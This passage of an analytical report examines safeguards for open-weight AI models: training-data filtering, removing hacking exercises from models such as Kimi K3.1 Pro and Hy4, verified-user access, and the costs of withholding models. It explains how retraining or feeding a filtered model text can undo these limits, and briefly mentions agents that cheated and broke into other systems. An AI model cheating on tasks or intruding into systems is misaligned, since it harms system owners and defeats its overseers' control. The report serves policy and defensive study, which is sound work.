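That is still very little computation. For a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, training on 300 million tokens takes about 6×10^19 operations, which would cost less than $400 even at slow speeds and high chip rental prices. An attacker with that much money could probably afford ten times as much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and think good training material would be harder to get. The harmless questions and documents they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would take rarer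 expertise. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack that expertise, who are also the people a model might otherwise help most.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool. Combining the filter with another safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained them and supplied the relevant text. The experiment used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and they answered only multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues say the method needs testing on larger models to find out whether it still works as models improve.

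They expect filtering to work for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text. It seems to work much less well for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests, because a model can learn those from almost any text. If they are right, filtering would partly address the biological risk but would not address loss of control. The July agents' tendency to cheat and break into other systems did not come from a few documents that OpenAI could have left out.

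Hacking skill is harder to filter out of a model than biological knowledge because so much of it is programming skill. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why a program crashed and reason about what is in memory. It needs the same skills to help a programmer fix the crash. A developer can leave manuals on breaking into systems out of the training data, but removing the model's understanding of memory errors would also make it worse at preventing them.

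The developer can also choose not to train the model with exercises in which it learns hacking by trial and error. Z.ai deliberately included such exercises when training GLM-5.3. Moonshot removed them from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, along with hacking-related text, but kept general coding.

### Whether the reductions worked

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks but still did better than its predecessor. Filtering therefore slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but didn't stop it, as one would expect if much of the skill comes from programming. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Moonshot published them.

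K3.1 Pro's failure in Hacktron's PHP test is consistent with filtering having reduced its capability. But Hacktron didn't have the unfiltered version to compare it with, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash failed at the same point, so the test doesn't show whether filtering or some other weakness caused the failure.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If closed models improve next year, that limit will rise, and an open model could be much more dangerous than K3.1 Pro without exceeding it.

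Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November with similar limits, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent trained the model to identify and fix flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. The company's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave people more help with break-ins, and in its tests the model gave no meaningful help with harmful biological experiments. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests.

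Once the weights are released, other researchers could do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss and retrain the model on the missing material. If they could restore the lost ability for a few thousand dollars, leaving the material out would stop little more than casual misuse. Retraining is more likely to undo the limits on hacking than those on biology, because hacking exercises and published exploits are much easier to collect than dangerous biological data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that stripping out this material offers "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but can't eliminate the risk.

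The timing of these changes makes it hard to credit the Chinese government with them. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft export rules came out. It had already trained the model by then, so it must have decided on the filtering earlier. Tencent's model followed less than three weeks after the draft. The companies may have expected the rules or worried about their reputations after a summer of AI-driven attacks.

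### Access for verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai did something similar for two weeks. Registration works only while the weights stay private, so a developer can use it instead of publishing the weights or before publishing them.

Verification can keep out most people who won't give their names, and it lets the developer close the account of someone who lied. It also excludes legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them mean harm, and the check catches 90 of those while wrongly refusing 5 percent of everyone else. Ten dangerous applicants get in, and 495 honest ones are turned away. A stricter check would admit fewer dangerous applicants but refuse more honest ones. The honest people refused are likely to be those with the least paperwork, such as independent researchers and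 volunteers who maintain free software.

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that it reads. The provider of a closed model could therefore leave sensitive biology out of the weights and connect a database of it only for trusted users, a possibility that O'Brien and colleagues mention. With open weights, the model's ability to use what it reads is a weakness, since anybody can connect a database.

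Verified access protects people only until an open model can do the same work. For the kind of exploits Mythos Preview could write in April, that protection lasted until GLM-5.3 came out in late August. It may last longer against lengthy attacks and attacks on unfamiliar targets.

### What people would lose

The benefits of a new open model, like its risks, depend on what people already have. A hospital or software company that can't get the next one still has GLM-5.3, which can find flaws and was never subject to a delay of more than two weeks. Withholding a model that is only slightly better would therefore make little difference to defenders or attackers. If the model is much better, withholding it would hinder both groups substantially, and the outcome would depend on how many defenders can get a comparable closed model.

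Many organisations can't get access to a closed model, or can't get it in time. Some aren't allowed to send confidential code to an outside company, and some need a model during an emergency, as Hugging Face did in July. Moonshot argues that open models help people examine older systems that receive little attention. A restriction would do less damage if the owners of such systems were guaranteed access to closed models, though someone would have to pay for it.

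If a restriction covered only the few most capable models, researchers would lose less than the general argument for openness suggests. O'Brien and colleagues used small models in their experiments, which such a rule would not have affected. It would make their next question, whether filtering still works in much stronger models, harder to study unless developers gave outside researchers access.

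Competition is a more lasting concern, because people who build products on open models would depend on the remaining closed services. Shivam describes the uncertainty that China's draft creates for Indian companies using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. American restrictions can have a similar effect. The suspension of Fable 5 in June created an opening for Chinese rivals, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). A government that restricts its own developers for safety may therefore send their customers to developers it can't supervise.
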